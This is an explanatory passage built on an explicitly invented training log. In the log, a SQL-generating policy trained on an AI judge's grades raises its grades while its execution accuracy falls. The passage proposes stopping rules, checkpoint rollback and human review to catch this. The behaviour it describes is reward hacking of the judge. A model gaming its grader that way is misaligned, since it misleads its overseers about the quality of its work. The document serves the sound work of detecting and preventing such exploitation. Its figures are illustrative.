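Here is an invented log for a policy trained only on a judge's five grades. Every 100 steps, the policy writes one query for each of 500 held-out questions. Both judges grade all 500 queries, and the trainer runs them.

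| Step | Training judge's average grade | Second judge's average grade | Execution accuracy | Excellent queries that fail execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 31% | 20 of 165 (12%) |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 40% | 28 of 215 (13%) |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 45% | 38 of 250 (15%) |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 46% | 62 of 280 (22%) |
| 400 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 43% | 105 of 310 (34%) |
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 38% | 168 of 350 (48%) |

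All the measures improve until step 200. Between steps 200 and 400, the training judge's average grade rises from 0.63 to 0.78 while accuracy falls from 45 to 43 percent. The fall in accuracy could be chance, but the number of queries graded Excellent that fail also grows from 38 to 105, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The second judge's grades also nearly stop rising.

The trainer should stop at step 400 rather than wait for the clear loss of accuracy at step 500. A simple rule, fixed before training, would be to stop when, compared with 200 steps earlier, the average grade is higher, accuracy has not improved, and a larger share of the queries graded Excellent fail. Step 400 is the first point in this log that meets all three conditions.

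The version from step 200 is probably the best one to go back to, because its accuracy is about the same as at step 300 and fewer of its Excellent grades are wrong. Jing and colleagues chose the version of each policy with the highest smoothed training reward. That is reasonable when the reward comes from execution, but here it would select step 500, the version that has exploited the judge most.

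Before restarting, someone who knows SQL should read the 105 failed queries that the judge graded Excellent. Reading a sample at every check is better, because the numbers don't show what the policy has learned. If most of the queries lack a DISTINCT, the trainer can correct the judge's instructions and add similar queries to the judge's accuracy test, or stop giving high rewards to queries that fail execution. If most are correct and the reference queries are wrong, the trainer needs to fix the references instead.

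The trainer used the 500 questions in deciding when to stop training and which version to keep, so the accuracy measured on them may be slightly too high. The final score should come from running the policy's queries on questions that were not used in either decision.
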